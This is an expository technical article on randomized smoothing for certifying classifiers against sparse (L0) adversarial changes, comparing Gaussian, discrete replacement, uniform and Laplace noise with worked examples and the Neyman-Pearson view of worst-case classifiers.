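# Certified robustness to sparse changes: randomized smoothing with uniform, discrete and other non-Gaussian noise

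## Sparse attacks and certificates from averaging over noise

Randomized smoothing builds classifiers whose predictions provably stay the same when an adversary alters the input within a stated limit. It runs an ordinary classifier on many randomly perturbed copies of an input and returns the most common class. The best-known version adds Gaussian noise and protects against alterations that are small in total size. In many attacks, however, the adversary completely changes a few pixels, words or bits and leaves the rest of the input alone. Smoothing can also prove stability against these sparse changes, but the strength of the guarantee depends heavily on the kind of noise.

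### An adversary who changes a few coordinates

Write an input as a list of d coordinates, x = (x₁, …, x_d). The L0 distance between two inputs is the number of coordinates in which they differ. An L0 adversary of radius r may change at most r coordinates, each to any permitted value, so the inputs within reach are

B_r(x) = { x′ : x′ differs from x in at most r coordinates }.

The budget limits only the number of pixels changed, so turning a black pixel slightly grey uses as much of it as turning the pixel white. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen (2025) point out in *Tight Robustness Certification Through the Convex Hull of ℓ0 Attacks* that the set of images differing from x in at most r pixels is not convex, which is awkward because most tools for verifying neural networks work with convex sets. For example, when r = 1, averaging a copy of x with its first pixel altered and a copy with its second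 pixel altered gives an image that differs from x in two pixels and so falls outside the set.

Sparse attacks became widely known through their most extreme form, which changes a single pixel. In *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks*, Su, Vargas and Sakurai (2017) used an evolutionary search to find that pixel. They could push 68.36% of the test images in a version of CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes) and 16.04% of test images from ImageNet (larger photographs in 1,000 classes) to at least one wrong class.

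Sparse attacks also apply to data other than images. Lee, Yuan and colleagues (2019) classified molecules as well as images in *Tight Certificates of Adversarial Robustness for Randomly Smoothed Classifiers*. They represented each molecule by a "Morgan fingerprint" of 1,024 bits that record which chemical substructures are present. A graph can also be represented as a binary vector, with one bit per pair of nodes, so adding or deleting an edge flips one bit. In a sentence, the coordinates are the words, and the adversary replaces up to r of them.

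For a binary vector, one could in principle try every alteration. A 1,024-bit fingerprint has about 178 million neighbours that differ in exactly three bits and about 9.3 trillion that differ in exactly five. With no limit on r, there are 2¹⁰²⁴ vectors to try. For a black-box model there is no shortcut, because the classifier might return a different class on any vector left unchecked. Lee and colleagues ran such an exhaustive search on 784-pixel black-and-white images of handwritten digits, but only up to r = 2, which already means 307,720 altered versions of each image.

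### A failed attack is not a proof

An attack searches for an altered input that changes the prediction. Finding one shows that the classifier is vulnerable at x, but failing to find one doesn't show that it is robust there, because a better search may still succeed. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) compared several attacks on one standard CIFAR-10 network, using the same 2,000 test images and allowing each attack to change at most five pixels. The network still classified 61.1% of the images correctly after an attack called GreedyPixel, but only 6.0% after the paper's own attack.

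Training against a particular attack makes this worse. One network in the same comparison was trained on examples from a gradient-based attack. It still classified about 75% of images correctly when that attack changed 20 pixels, but only 35.2% when a random search did. Undefended networks also remain fragile at higher resolution. A standard ImageNet network classified 17.2% of images correctly after an attack on 20 pixels and 3.3% after an attack on 50 pixels, which is 0.1% of the image.

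A certificate is a proof that a classifier's prediction is the same for every input within a stated distance of x. Certificates give a lower bound on the classifier's true robustness, and attacks give an upper bound.

One way to obtain certificates is to analyse the network itself. With 784 pixels there are 2.4 × 10¹² sets of five pixels and 3.2 × 10¹⁴ sets of six, and each set stands for a whole range of possible values. Shapira, Wiesel and colleagues (2024), in *Boosting Few-Pixel Robustness Verification via Covering Verification Designs*, avoid going through them singly. If a prediction withstands arbitrary changes to a large block of pixels, it withstands every five-pixel attack inside that block, so the verifier needs only a collection of blocks that together contain every set of five. (Seven blocks of three points, for instance, are enough to contain all 21 pairs among seven points.)

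The approach has improved quickly. *FocusBranch* (Deng, He and colleagues, 2026) verified 87.2% of its candidate cases at five pixels on fully connected networks and 85.9% on convolutional ones, compared with 42.5% and 61.4% for the strongest earlier verifier. However, its images measure at most 32 by 32 pixels, and the method has to work through the network's layers. Smoothing needs no access to the classifier's internals and has produced certificates for ImageNet since 2019, but those certificates apply to the smoothed classifier, not the original one.

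### Voting over noisy copies

The starting point is the base classifier f, an ordinary classifier of any kind. A noise distribution is a rule that turns x into a random perturbed copy φ(x). It may add something to each coordinate, but it may equally replace or delete coordinates. The vote share of a class is the probability that f returns that class on a perturbed copy:

p = Pr( f(φ(x)) = class ).

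The smoothed classifier g returns the class with the largest vote share, and p denotes that share. The simplest way to derive a certificate assumes that p is above one half. If the same class's share at an altered input x′ is also above one half, g returns that class at x′ too, regardless of the number of classes.

Levine and Feizi (2019) explain in *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation* why noise helps. When the noise is much larger than the difference between x and x′, almost any noisy copy of x could have come from x′ with nearly the same probability. The votes at the two inputs can then differ only by a limited amount, so a class with a large enough lead at x also wins at x′. Computing this limit means finding, among all classifiers with vote share p at x, the one whose share drops most at x′.

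The certified radius at x is the largest distance for which the certificate holds. Certified accuracy at r is the share of test inputs that g classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least r. Suppose g misclassifies two of five test images and classifies the other three correctly with certified radii 1, 2 and 3. Certified accuracy is then 60% at r = 1, 40% at r = 2 and 20% at r = 3. Nobody can compute p exactly for a neural network, so experiments replace it with a lower confidence bound from sampled copies.

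The guarantee holds for any base classifier f, but it is of little use if f performs poorly on noisy inputs. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) reports that tree ensembles trained only on clean network-traffic data were so unstable under noise that the smoothed version mostly abstained. The usual remedy is to train f on perturbed copies of the training data.

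### The Gaussian certificate

Earlier work had proved guarantees for smoothing, but loose ones. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, found the exact answer for Gaussian noise. Add to each coordinate an independent normal variable with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, and let p be above one half. The smoothed prediction is then the same at every x′ whose ordinary straight-line (L2) distance from x is less than

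R = σ Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution function: Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p. With σ = 0.5, a vote share of 0.90 gives a radius of 0.64 and a vote share of 0.99 gives 1.16.

The formula can be explained geometrically. The noisy copies of x form a round cloud centred on x, and the noisy copies of x′ form an identical cloud centred on x′. The classifier f assigns a class to every point in space, and a fraction p of the first cloud gets the winning class. In the worst case, f gives the winning class to as little of the second cloud as possible. Cohen and colleagues showed that this happens when a plane at right angles to the line from x to x′ separates the classes, with all points on x's side in the winning class and all points beyond the plane in another. For x's side to contain a fraction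 p of the first cloud, the plane must be at a distance σ Φ⁻¹(p) from x. As the cloud moves towards the plane, the winning class keeps its majority until the cloud's centre reaches the plane, when half the cloud lies on each side. The certified radius is therefore the distance from x to the plane.

Because f could be such a flat-cut classifier, nobody can certify a larger radius from p alone. A certificate with this property is called tight. This one is also classifier-agnostic, because the only thing it uses about f is the vote share.

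On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of test images at radius 0.5, 37% at 1.0, 19% at 2.0 and 12% at 3.0, choosing the best σ for each radius. More noise allows a larger radius but lowers ordinary accuracy, which fell from 67% at σ = 0.25 to 44% at σ = 1.

### Using it against sparse changes

If every coordinate lies between 0 and 1, changing r of them moves the input by at most √r, since the squared distance is a sum of r terms, each at most 1. A Gaussian certificate with R greater than √r is therefore also an L0 certificate of radius r. The required vote share, above which radius r is certified, is Φ(√r / σ).

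| L0 radius r | Distance √r | Required vote share, σ = 0.5 | Required vote share, σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.977 | 0.841 |
| 2 | 1.41 | 0.998 | 0.921 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.99997 | 0.977 |
| 9 | 3 | above 0.999999 | 0.999 |

The ImageNet figures above therefore translate into 37% certified accuracy against one changed coordinate, 19% against four and 12% against nine. An L2 radius below 1 does not cover changing even one coordinate from 0 to 1. The intrusion-detection paper certifies radii of at most 0.15 for inputs that include binary flags. It calls the result conservative for those flags because no adversary within the budget can flip one, and it leaves discrete noise to future work. But flipping a flag moves the input by 1, so the certificate does not cover that attack.

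The conversion also wastes information when the data are discrete, mainly because of the noisy copies the classifier receives. Gaussian noise can turn a 0 into 0.37 or −1.2, and these values are evidence about the original bit, since −1.2 indicates a 0 far more strongly than 0.37 does. The certificate must hold for every f, including one whose output depends on all of that evidence. The change of distance loses nothing for binary data, because flipping r bits moves a vector by exactly √r, and the Gaussian bound at that distance is tight for classifiers that receive Gaussian copies. Graded values add some slack, because a coordinate at 0.5 can move by only 0.5.

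Suppose instead that we round each noisy coordinate to 0 or 1 before passing it to f. Each bit then keeps its value with probability Φ(0.5/σ), which is 0.69 at σ = 1, and flips otherwise. The worst case is milder because the output of f can depend only on the rounded values. For σ = 1 and one flipped bit, the required vote share falls from 0.841 to 0.777.

Lee and colleagues measured the difference on their black-and-white digits. For the same smoothed network, the average certified radius was 1.799 pixels with the Gaussian calculation and 3.456 with the discrete one. At r = 5, the certified accuracies were 2.1% and 35.7%, respectively. Training a network directly on Gaussian noise raised the Gaussian average to 2.378, still well below the discrete average.

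Guang-He Lee, Yang Yuan, Shiyu Chang and Tommi Jaakkola introduced the discrete alternative in that paper, released in June 2019. Their noise keeps each coordinate with a fixed probability and otherwise replaces it with another permitted value chosen at random. They used this noise to derive tight L0 certificates for discrete inputs.

### Colour channels or whole pixels

A colour pixel has three values, for red, green and blue, and papers differ on what counts as one coordinate. Lee and colleagues count each channel separately, so a 224 by 224 ImageNet picture has 150,528 coordinates. Levine and Feizi count whole pixels, so the same picture has 50,176, and altering a pixel counts as one change however many of its channels are altered. The work on attacks and exact verification described above also counts pixels.

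Jia, Wang and colleagues (2020) explain in *Almost Tight L0-norm Certified Robustness of Top-k Predictions against Adversarial Perturbations* that protection against changes to r whole pixels requires a channel-wise L0 radius of 3r, or an L2 radius of √(3r). The 33.8% certified accuracy that Lee and colleagues report for three coordinates on ImageNet therefore appears in Jia and colleagues' comparison as the result for one pixel. The Gaussian method's 12% at L2 radius 3 applies to nine channels, or three pixels. At five pixels its certified accuracy is zero, because the required radius, √15 ≈ 3.87, exceeds the roughly 3.81 that even a unanimous vote of 100,000 samples can certify at σ = 1, the largest noise level Jia and colleagues tried.

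Comparisons of certified radii can mislead when the units differ. Levine and Feizi report a median certified radius on ImageNet of 16 pixels for their method and 1 for that of Lee and colleagues, and note that this 1 is a single channel of a single pixel. Lee and colleagues' median would be zero in whole pixels, because fewer than half the images have a certificate for three channels.

The same question arises for tabular data, where a classifier often receives a field such as marital status as several bits, one per category, with only one bit set to 1. Changing the category flips two bits, but *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (2026) counts such a change to a census record as one modified field.

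## Finding the worst classifier consistent with a vote share

For Gaussian noise, the worst base classifier with a given vote share has a flat decision boundary. Lee and colleagues gave a general method that also finds the worst classifier for discrete noise, where the geometric reasoning used for Gaussian noise doesn't apply.

### One altered input at a time

Take a clean input x, a single altered input x′, and the class that g returns at x, with vote share p. Let h be any classifier whatsoever, and let h(z) be the probability that it returns this class when it receives the copy z. An ordinary classifier has h(z) equal to 0 or 1 for each z, but h may also decide at random. Lee and colleagues define

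ρ(p) = the smallest possible vote share of h at x′, over all classifiers h whose vote share at x is p.

The real base classifier f is one of the candidates, so its vote share at x′ is at least ρ(p). This lower bound is the point-wise certificate. If ρ(p) is above one half, g returns the same class at x′ as at x. The regional certificate extends this guarantee to the whole ball B_r(x) and holds if ρ(p) is above one half for every x′ in the ball.

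As it stands, the minimisation has one unknown, h(z), for every possible copy z, which makes 2¹⁰²⁴ unknowns for a molecular fingerprint.

### Grouping copies by likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio of a copy z is

η(z) = Pr(φ(x) = z) / Pr(φ(x′) = z).

A ratio of 4 means z is four times as likely to arise from x as from x′. The ratio is infinite if only x can produce z, and zero if only x′ can. For continuous noise, the ratio uses densities instead of probabilities.

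All copies with the same ratio form one region. Region i has a clean mass P_i, the probability that a copy of x lands in it, and an altered mass Q_i, the probability that a copy of x′ does. Since every copy in region i has the same ratio η_i, P_i = η_i Q_i.

Within a region, only the average of h affects the vote shares. Suppose an input is a single coordinate with values 0, 1, 2 and 3, and the noise keeps its value with probability 0.7 and moves it to each other value with probability 0.1. The clean input x is 0 and the altered input x′ is 1. The copies 2 and 3 each arise with probability 0.1 from either input, so they form a region with ratio 1. A classifier that always returns the class on 2 and never on 3 gets a vote share of 0.1 from this region at both x and x′, as does a classifier that returns the class with probability 0.5 on each copy.

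The general argument is equally short. Replace h(z) throughout region i by its average h_i, weighting each copy by its probability of arising from x. The vote share at x stays the same by the definition of an average. At x′, every copy in the region has its old probability divided by the same number η_i, so the relative weights are identical and the vote share there doesn't change either. We can therefore look for the worst classifier among those that are constant on each region. With n regions, the problem becomes:

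minimise h₁Q₁ + … + h_nQ_n, subject to h₁P₁ + … + h_nP_n = p and 0 ≤ h_i ≤ 1.

This is a linear programme, the form in which Bojchevski, Klicpera and Günnemann (2020), in *Efficient Robustness Certificates for Discrete Data*, present it.

### Filling the regions in order

Each unit of vote share that h gains at x from region i adds 1/η_i units at x′, so regions with a higher ratio add less at x′. Let the regions be numbered so that η₁ ≥ η₂ ≥ … ≥ η_n. The worst classifier must reach a vote share of p at x while keeping its share at x′ as low as possible. It therefore returns the class throughout region 1, then throughout region 2, and so on until its share at x reaches p. Including all of the last region would usually push that share above p, so the classifier returns the class there with just enough probability to reach p.

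Let H be the number of that last region, meaning the smallest H for which P₁ + … + P_H is at least p. Lemma 2 of Lee and colleagues then gives

ρ(p) = Q₁ + … + Q_{H−1} + (p − P₁ − … − P_{H−1}) / η_H.

The sum covers the regions that the classifier fills completely, and the final term covers the partly filled one. A region that x′ can never reach has an infinite ratio and adds nothing to the total. The worst classifier never returns the class in a region that x can never reach, because that region contributes no votes at x.

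To prove that no classifier does worse, compare this classifier, h\*, with any other classifier h that has the same vote share at x. Because h\* always returns the class in the regions before H and never returns it in the regions after H, h can have no more clean mass than h\* before H and no less after it. Their totals are equal, so h differs from h\* only by moving some clean mass from regions with higher ratios to regions with lower ones. Each unit of clean mass moved contributes at most 1/η_H to the vote share at x′ in its original region and at least 1/η_H in its new one, so the move cannot reduce the vote share at x′.

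### A single bit

Let the input be one bit, which the noise keeps with probability α = 0.8 and flips otherwise. The adversary flips the bit. There are two possible noisy copies, and each is its own region.

| Copy | Clean mass | Altered mass | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original bit | 0.8 | 0.2 | 4 |
| The flipped bit | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1/4 |

The worst classifier uses the original bit first. Up to p = 0.8 it needs nothing else, and ρ(p) = p/4. Beyond that, every further unit of vote share at x brings four units at x′:

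ρ(p) = 0.2 + 4(p − 0.8) for p above 0.8.

The guaranteed share at x′ passes one half when p = 0.8 + 0.3/4 = 0.875, which is the required vote share for r = 1. The guaranteed share is 0.4 at p = 0.85 and 0.6 at p = 0.9.

At p = 0.875, the worst classifier always returns the class when it receives the original bit and does so 37.5% of the time when it receives the flipped one. Its vote share at x′ is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.375 = 0.5. A classifier that ignores the bit and returns the class 87.5% of the time has the same vote share at x, but 0.7 of it comes from the original bit instead of 0.8, and 0.175 from the flipped bit instead of 0.075. Moving that 0.1 from the original bit to the flipped bit subtracts 0.025 from the vote share at x′ and adds 0.4, which brings it to 0.875.

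The same calculation with α = Φ(0.5) ≈ 0.6915 gives the required vote share of 0.777 mentioned earlier for rounded Gaussian noise.

### Why an underestimate of p is safe

Using a lower confidence bound in place of p is safe only if ρ never falls as p rises. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) proves this by scaling. For any q smaller than p, take the worst classifier at vote share p and suppose its probability of returning the class is multiplied by q/p on every copy. The new classifier has a vote share of exactly q at x and (q/p)ρ(p) at x′. The worst classifier at q has a share at x′ no larger than that, so ρ(q) ≤ (q/p)ρ(p) ≤ ρ(p).

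Underestimating the vote share can therefore prevent a valid certificate but cannot produce a false one. If the true vote share for the single bit is 0.90, a lower bound of 0.88 still guarantees a vote share of at least 0.52 at x′. A lower bound of 0.87 guarantees only 0.48, which is too low to certify the prediction even though it is stable.

In the single-bit example, raising p from 0.7 to 0.8 improves the guarantee by 0.025, while raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 improves it by 0.4. The gain is larger at high vote shares because the slope of ρ in region i is 1/η_i, which increases as the worst classifier runs out of regions with high ratios.

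### Hypothesis tests and knapsacks

Finding the worst classifier is equivalent to a problem that statisticians solved long before randomized smoothing existed. In that problem, a detector receives one noisy copy and raises an alarm to signal that the copy came from x′. Any classifier can serve as such a detector if we count every answer other than the winning class as an alarm. Its false-alarm rate is then 1 − p, and its detection rate is one minus the winning class's vote share at x′. The worst classifier is the detector with the highest detection rate among those with a false-alarm rate of 1 − p.

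Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proved in 1933 that the best detector raises the alarm when the likelihood ratio falls below a threshold. By their lemma, the prediction is certified as stable if the best detector with a false-alarm rate of 1 − p would catch the alteration less than half the time. For the single bit, a detector with a false-alarm rate of 12.5% can catch the alteration exactly half the time.

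The Gaussian certificate is another application of the lemma. The logarithm of the likelihood ratio is

( ‖z − x′‖² − ‖z − x‖² ) / 2σ².

The squared terms in z cancel, so the ratio changes only along the line from x to x′. Copies with the same ratio therefore lie on a plane perpendicular to that line, and taking copies in order of decreasing ratio produces the flat cut. If x′ is at distance D from x, the worst vote share is Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − D/σ), which falls to one half at the certified radius given earlier.

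Gaussian noise never needs a partly filled region, because each plane has probability zero and the cut can be placed to match any p. In discrete spaces, as *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* explains, a single value of the ratio can have positive probability, so a yes-or-no threshold usually overshoots or undershoots p. On the single bit, a deterministic classifier can only have a vote share of 0, 0.2, 0.8 or 1, so reaching 0.875 requires a random decision on the flipped bit. K. D. Tocher extended the Neyman–Pearson theory to discrete distributions in 1950, and Lee and colleagues cite his work as the source of a similar lemma.

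Chen and colleagues describe the same calculation as a fractional knapsack problem. In the usual version, a thief fills a bag of limited capacity with powders of different value per kilogram, and the best plan is to take the most valuable powder first and part of the last one. Here each noisy copy is an item. Its weight is its probability of arising from x, its value is its probability of arising from x′, and the total weight must equal p while the total value is as small as possible. (A version with indivisible items, for base classifiers that never decide at random, can give slightly better bounds.)

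The knapsack calculation also works with thresholds other than one half. Chen and colleagues certify detectors that flag a prompt as harmful when the smoothed score reaches a threshold τ, which may be far below one half. Certification then requires the worst-case score to be at least τ. For the single bit and τ = 0.1, a score of 0.4 at x is enough for certification.

### From one altered input to the whole ball

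An L0 ball contains many altered inputs, but for many kinds of noise one calculation covers them all. Under replacement noise, each coordinate keeps its value with probability α and otherwise moves to one of the K other values, all equally likely. These probabilities don't depend on the coordinate's position or current value. We can therefore reorder coordinates and relabel values to turn any two inputs that differ in r places into the same standard pair, in which one input is all zeros and the other is r ones followed by zeros. This doesn't change the masses or ratios, so ρ(p) depends on x′ only through r. Lee and colleagues call this function ρ_r.

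The noise acts on each coordinate independently, so a coordinate that the adversary leaves unchanged contributes the same factor to the probability of z under x and under x′, and this factor cancels in the ratio. The required vote share for one flipped bit is therefore 0.875 whether the input has one bit or 1,024. For larger r, the remaining work is to count the regions and compute their masses.

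The ball also contains inputs that differ from x in fewer than r places, but the worst-case vote share at these inputs is never lower than at inputs that differ in exactly r places. Suppose a classifier has a low vote share at an input x′ that differs from x in two places, and let x″ differ from x in those two places and a third. A new classifier can replace the third coordinate of every copy it receives with a fresh noisy version of x's own value, and then apply the old classifier. Its vote share at x is the same as the old classifier's, and its vote share at x″ equals the old classifier's at x′. The worst case at three changes is therefore at least as bad as the worst case at two. Bojchevski and colleagues use the same fact and check only inputs at the full radius.

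Because ρ_r rises with p, each r has a single required vote share, the value of p at which ρ_r equals one half. This value depends on the noise and r, but not on the image or the network, so an experimenter can compute the required vote shares once and then certify each test input by finding the largest r whose required vote share is below that input's p.

Other noise distributions have different symmetries. Gaussian noise is the same in every direction, so its certificate depends only on the straight-line distance between the original and changed inputs. Noise that flips ones more often than zeros is less symmetric, so its certificate depends on how many ones and how many zeros the adversary flips.

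### What "tight" means

With two classes, the certificate is tight in the sense that no method can certify radius r from f's vote share p at x alone when ρ_r(p) is at most one half. For any x′ at distance r, Lemma 2 gives a classifier with vote share p at x and at most one half at x′, and f could be that classifier.

The constructed classifier may choose its answer at random, whereas a trained network normally gives the same answer each time it is given the same copy. This difference is negligible when one bit of a long input is flipped, because each region then contains a huge number of copies. A deterministic classifier can approximate the required fraction by returning the class on only some of them. With 1,024 bits and α = 0.8, it can get within 10⁻⁹⁹ of that fraction.

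The bound is tight over the set of all classifiers with vote share p, but it can still be loose for the particular classifier in use. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) notes that any two functions with the same smoothed value at x have the same worst-case bound. For example, a classifier with vote share 0.85 that ignores the altered bit is unaffected by the change, but it gets no certificate because another classifier with vote share 0.85 could fall to 0.4.

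Lee and colleagues measured the gap by exhaustive search on black-and-white digits, using α = 0.8. The smoothed classifier stayed correct under every one-pixel alteration on 95.4% of test images, and the certificate covered 92.1%. For two pixels, the figures were 92.6% and 77.4%. The certificate therefore missed stable, correct predictions on 3.3% of the test images at one pixel and 15.2% at two.

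### More than two classes

With more than two classes, a share above one half is sufficient to win but not necessary. A class with 40% of the votes wins if no rival has more than 30%. The one-half rule certifies nothing in this case, because it treats all the remaining votes as if they went to a single rival.

A sharper rule also uses the rivals' vote shares at x. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) sets it out in general form. If a rival has vote share q at x, then "any class but this rival" has share 1 − q. The same worst-case calculation shows that this combined share is at least ρ(1 − q) at x′, so the rival's own share there is at most 1 − ρ(1 − q). The prediction is stable if

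ρ(p) > 1 − ρ(1 − q)

for every rival. Return to the single bit, with vote shares of 0.85 for the winning class and 0.05 for each of three rivals. The winning class keeps at least 0.4 at x′, and each rival can reach at most 1 − ρ(0.95) = 0.2. The sharper rule certifies the prediction, while the one-half rule rejects it. If there were only one rival, with vote share 0.15, it could reach 0.6 and both rules would reject.

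The rule gives the exact answer when the vote shares of all the classes are known. The winning class loses the most vote share when the classifier assigns it the copies with the highest likelihood ratios, and the rival gains the most when the classifier assigns it those with the lowest. These two sets need not overlap, because the two classes' vote shares at x add up to at most one. A single classifier can therefore produce both extremes and divide the remaining copies among the other classes.

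For Gaussian noise, Cohen and colleagues give the corresponding radius as (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q)), where q is the runner-up's share. With σ = 0.5, p = 0.80 and q = 0.05, the radius is 0.62, compared with 0.42 from p alone.

The sharper rule needs a lower bound on p and upper bounds on the rivals' shares that all hold at once, so each bound must be estimated more cautiously. This reduces the lower bound on p, which can weaken the certificate more than knowing about the rivals strengthens it. Bojchevski and colleagues got better certificates from the sharper rule in most but not all of their experiments. Lee and colleagues use the one-half rule, as do Cohen and colleagues in their experiments.

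## Uniform, Laplace and other continuous noise

Applying Lemma 2 requires only the regions of equal likelihood ratio and their masses, and with uniform noise there are four regions. Lee and colleagues work through this case as an introduction to their discrete noise. It yields certificates for two more distances, L1 (the sum of the sizes of all the changes) and L∞ (the size of the largest change).

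### Two overlapping cubes

Uniform smoothing adds an independent number, drawn uniformly between −γ and γ, to each coordinate. The noisy copies of x are spread evenly over a cube of side 2γ centred on x, and those of x′ over a cube of the same size centred on x′.

| Region | Likelihood ratio | What the worst classifier does there |
|---|---|---|
| Only in the cube around x | Infinite | Returns the class here first |
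| In both cubes | 1 | Returns the class until its vote share reaches p |
| Only in the cube around x′ | 0 | Never returns the class |
| In neither cube | Undefined | Irrelevant, since no copy lands here |

Let V be the fraction of the cube around x that lies outside the other cube. Votes from that part count at x and vanish at x′, while votes from the overlap count equally at both. The worst classifier therefore loses exactly V:

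ρ(p) = p − V, or zero if p is below V.

The prediction is stable if p − V is above one half. If the adversary changes coordinate i by δᵢ, the overlap is a box with sides 2γ − |δᵢ|, so its share of the cube is the product

1 − V = (1 − |δ₁|/2γ) × … × (1 − |δ_d|/2γ),

provided no change exceeds 2γ.

An L1 adversary does most damage by spending the whole budget on one coordinate. With γ = 1, moving one coordinate by 1 leaves an overlap of 0.5, while moving two coordinates by 0.5 each leaves 0.5625. For a budget R the largest possible V is therefore R/2γ, and the certified L1 radius is

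R = γ(2p − 1).

With γ = 1 and p = 0.9, the certified radius is 0.8. Even with a unanimous vote, the radius cannot exceed γ, which is why Lee and colleagues call the certificate inadequate.

An L∞ adversary can move every coordinate by R at once, which shrinks the overlap to (1 − R/2γ)ᵈ. The certified radius becomes

R = 2γ(1 − (1.5 − p)^(1/d)).

For one coordinate, γ = 1 and p = 0.9, this radius is again 0.8. For ten coordinates it is 0.1, and for a 784-pixel image about 0.0013. Changing one pixel by that much reduces the overlap by only 0.065%, but 784 such reductions bring it down to 0.6. Neighbouring grey levels in an ordinary image file differ by 0.0039, so the certificate doesn't cover even the smallest change the file can store.

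### Changing r coordinates outright

Lee and colleagues do not apply the overlap argument to sparse changes, but it extends to them directly when every coordinate lies between 0 and 1. A changed coordinate then moves by at most 1, so it keeps at least 1 − 1/(2γ) of the overlap (for γ of at least one half). After r changes the overlap is at least (1 − 1/(2γ))ʳ, which gives

required vote share = 1.5 − (1 − 1/(2γ))ʳ.

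With γ = 2, the required vote share p is 0.75 for one changed coordinate and 0.9375 for two. Three changed coordinates cannot be certified, because the required share would be 1.078. Converting the L1 radius gives a worse result for two coordinates, because γ(2p − 1) reaches 2 only if the vote is unanimous. The L1 radius also covers moving a single coordinate by 2, which the range of the data forbids.

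Gaussian noise with the same standard deviation, 1.155, requires a top-class probability above 0.807, 0.890 and 0.933 for one, two and three changed coordinates. Uniform noise is therefore better for one change and worse for two or more. Certifying three changes with uniform noise requires γ above 2.42. Certifying ten requires γ above 7.46, at which point the noise on each pixel spans about fifteen times the range from black to white.

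On binary data, uniform noise either hides a bit completely or reveals it. With γ = 2, a 0 becomes a number between −2 and 2, and a 1 becomes a number between −1 and 3. Any result between −1 and 2 is equally likely from either bit, and three quarters of results fall in this range, so each bit is hidden with probability 0.75. The remaining quarter reveal the bit with certainty. The base classifier still has to learn which range of numbers gives no information about the bit.

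### Changes of unlimited size

These L0 certificates depend on the limited range of the data. If one coordinate is a sum of money with no upper limit, an adversary can raise it by more than 2γ. The cubes around x and x′ then no longer overlap, so the guaranteed vote share at x′ is zero even if the vote at x was unanimous.

Gaussian noise has no sharp edge, but the guarantee still disappears under large changes. With σ = 1 and p = 0.99, moving one coordinate by 5 reduces the guaranteed share to 0.004. Any other fixed additive noise has the same weakness because nearly all its probability lies within some finite distance of zero, so a large enough change moves almost all the noisy copies out of the range they occupied before.

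Clipping every value to a fixed range before adding the noise restores a bound. Noise that overwrites or hides a coordinate doesn't need clipping, because it removes the adversary's value, however extreme, whenever it is applied to that coordinate.

### Laplace noise

Laplace noise adds an independent value t to each coordinate, with density proportional to exp(−|t|/λ). Moving coordinate i by δᵢ changes the density at any point by a factor of at most exp(|δᵢ|/λ). These factors multiply across coordinates, so moving the input by an L1 distance of R changes the probability of any event by a factor of at most exp(R/λ).

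At x, all the other classes together have a vote share of 1 − p. At x′ they have at most (1 − p)exp(R/λ), which stays below one half for every distance less than

R = λ ln( 1 / (2(1 − p)) ).

With λ = 1 and p = 0.9, the radius is 1.61. *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (Yang, Duan and colleagues, 2020) credits this result to Teng, Lee and Yuan. The radius is tight, as shown by a classifier that returns a rival class whenever the first coordinate of the noisy copy exceeds its value in x by more than 1.61. The classifier returns the rival class with probability 0.1 at x, and with probability one half once the adversary has raised that coordinate by 1.61. An older formula by Lecuyer and colleagues, quoted in *Extensions and limitations of randomized smoothing for robustness guarantees* (Hayes, 2020), gives only 1.10 for the same λ and p.

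A fair comparison between noises fixes the standard deviation. Here it is 0.577, which corresponds to γ = 1 and λ = 0.408.

| Vote share | L1 radius, uniform | L1 radius, Gaussian | L1 radius, Laplace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.28 |
| 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| 0.99 | 0.98 | 1.34 | 1.60 |
| 0.999 | 1.00 | 1.78 | 2.54 |

The order reverses as the top class's vote share rises. To see why, let q be the combined vote share of the rival classes. Under uniform noise, q grows by at most 1/(2γ) per unit of L1 distance the input moves, whatever its current value. Under Laplace noise, q grows at a rate of at most q/λ, which is slow while the rivals have few votes and fast when they approach one half.

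Yang and colleagues use the differential method to turn such bounds on the growth rate into certificates. If Φ(q) is the maximum growth rate at q, the input must move at least dq/Φ(q) to raise q by a small amount dq. Adding up these distances from q = 1 − p to q = 1/2 gives a certified radius. A constant rate of 1/(2γ) gives the uniform formula, and a rate of q/λ gives the logarithm in the Laplace formula.

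### Fitting the noise to the adversary

The same paper studies which noise is best for a given distance. If the noise is uniform over a region S of volume 1, then, as with the cubes, moving the input can lower the vote share by as much as the volume of the part of S outside its shifted copy. For a small move, that volume is the length of the move times the area of the shadow S casts in that direction. The best region minimizes the largest loss over all the moves the adversary may make.

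Consider uniform noise over a two-dimensional shape of area 1. An L1 adversary's most damaging small moves run along an axis. Per unit moved, they can reduce the vote share by 1 if the shape is a square with sides parallel to the axes, 1.13 if it is a disc, and 1.41 if it is a diamond, which is the shape of the L1 ball itself. For the corresponding solids of volume 1 in high dimensions, these losses approach 1, 1.65 and 2.72.

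The general answer is the Wulff crystal, named after the physicist who in 1901 described the shape a crystal takes to minimise its surface energy. It consists of all the points that can be reached by adding one point from each of the line segments joining the centre of the adversary's ball to its corners. For L1 the corners lie on the axes, so the Wulff crystal is a cube. For L2 it is a ball. For L∞ it is a diamond in two dimensions and a twelve-sided solid in three, and in high dimensions it is so complicated that sampling from it is hard.

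Yang and colleagues extend the result to noise of varying density, where the Wulff crystal gives the shape of the density's contours. They prove that this shape is best among noises whose contours enclose the same volumes, but only for inputs whose vote share is barely above one half. This fits the table above, where uniform noise outperforms the alternatives at low vote shares but not at high ones.

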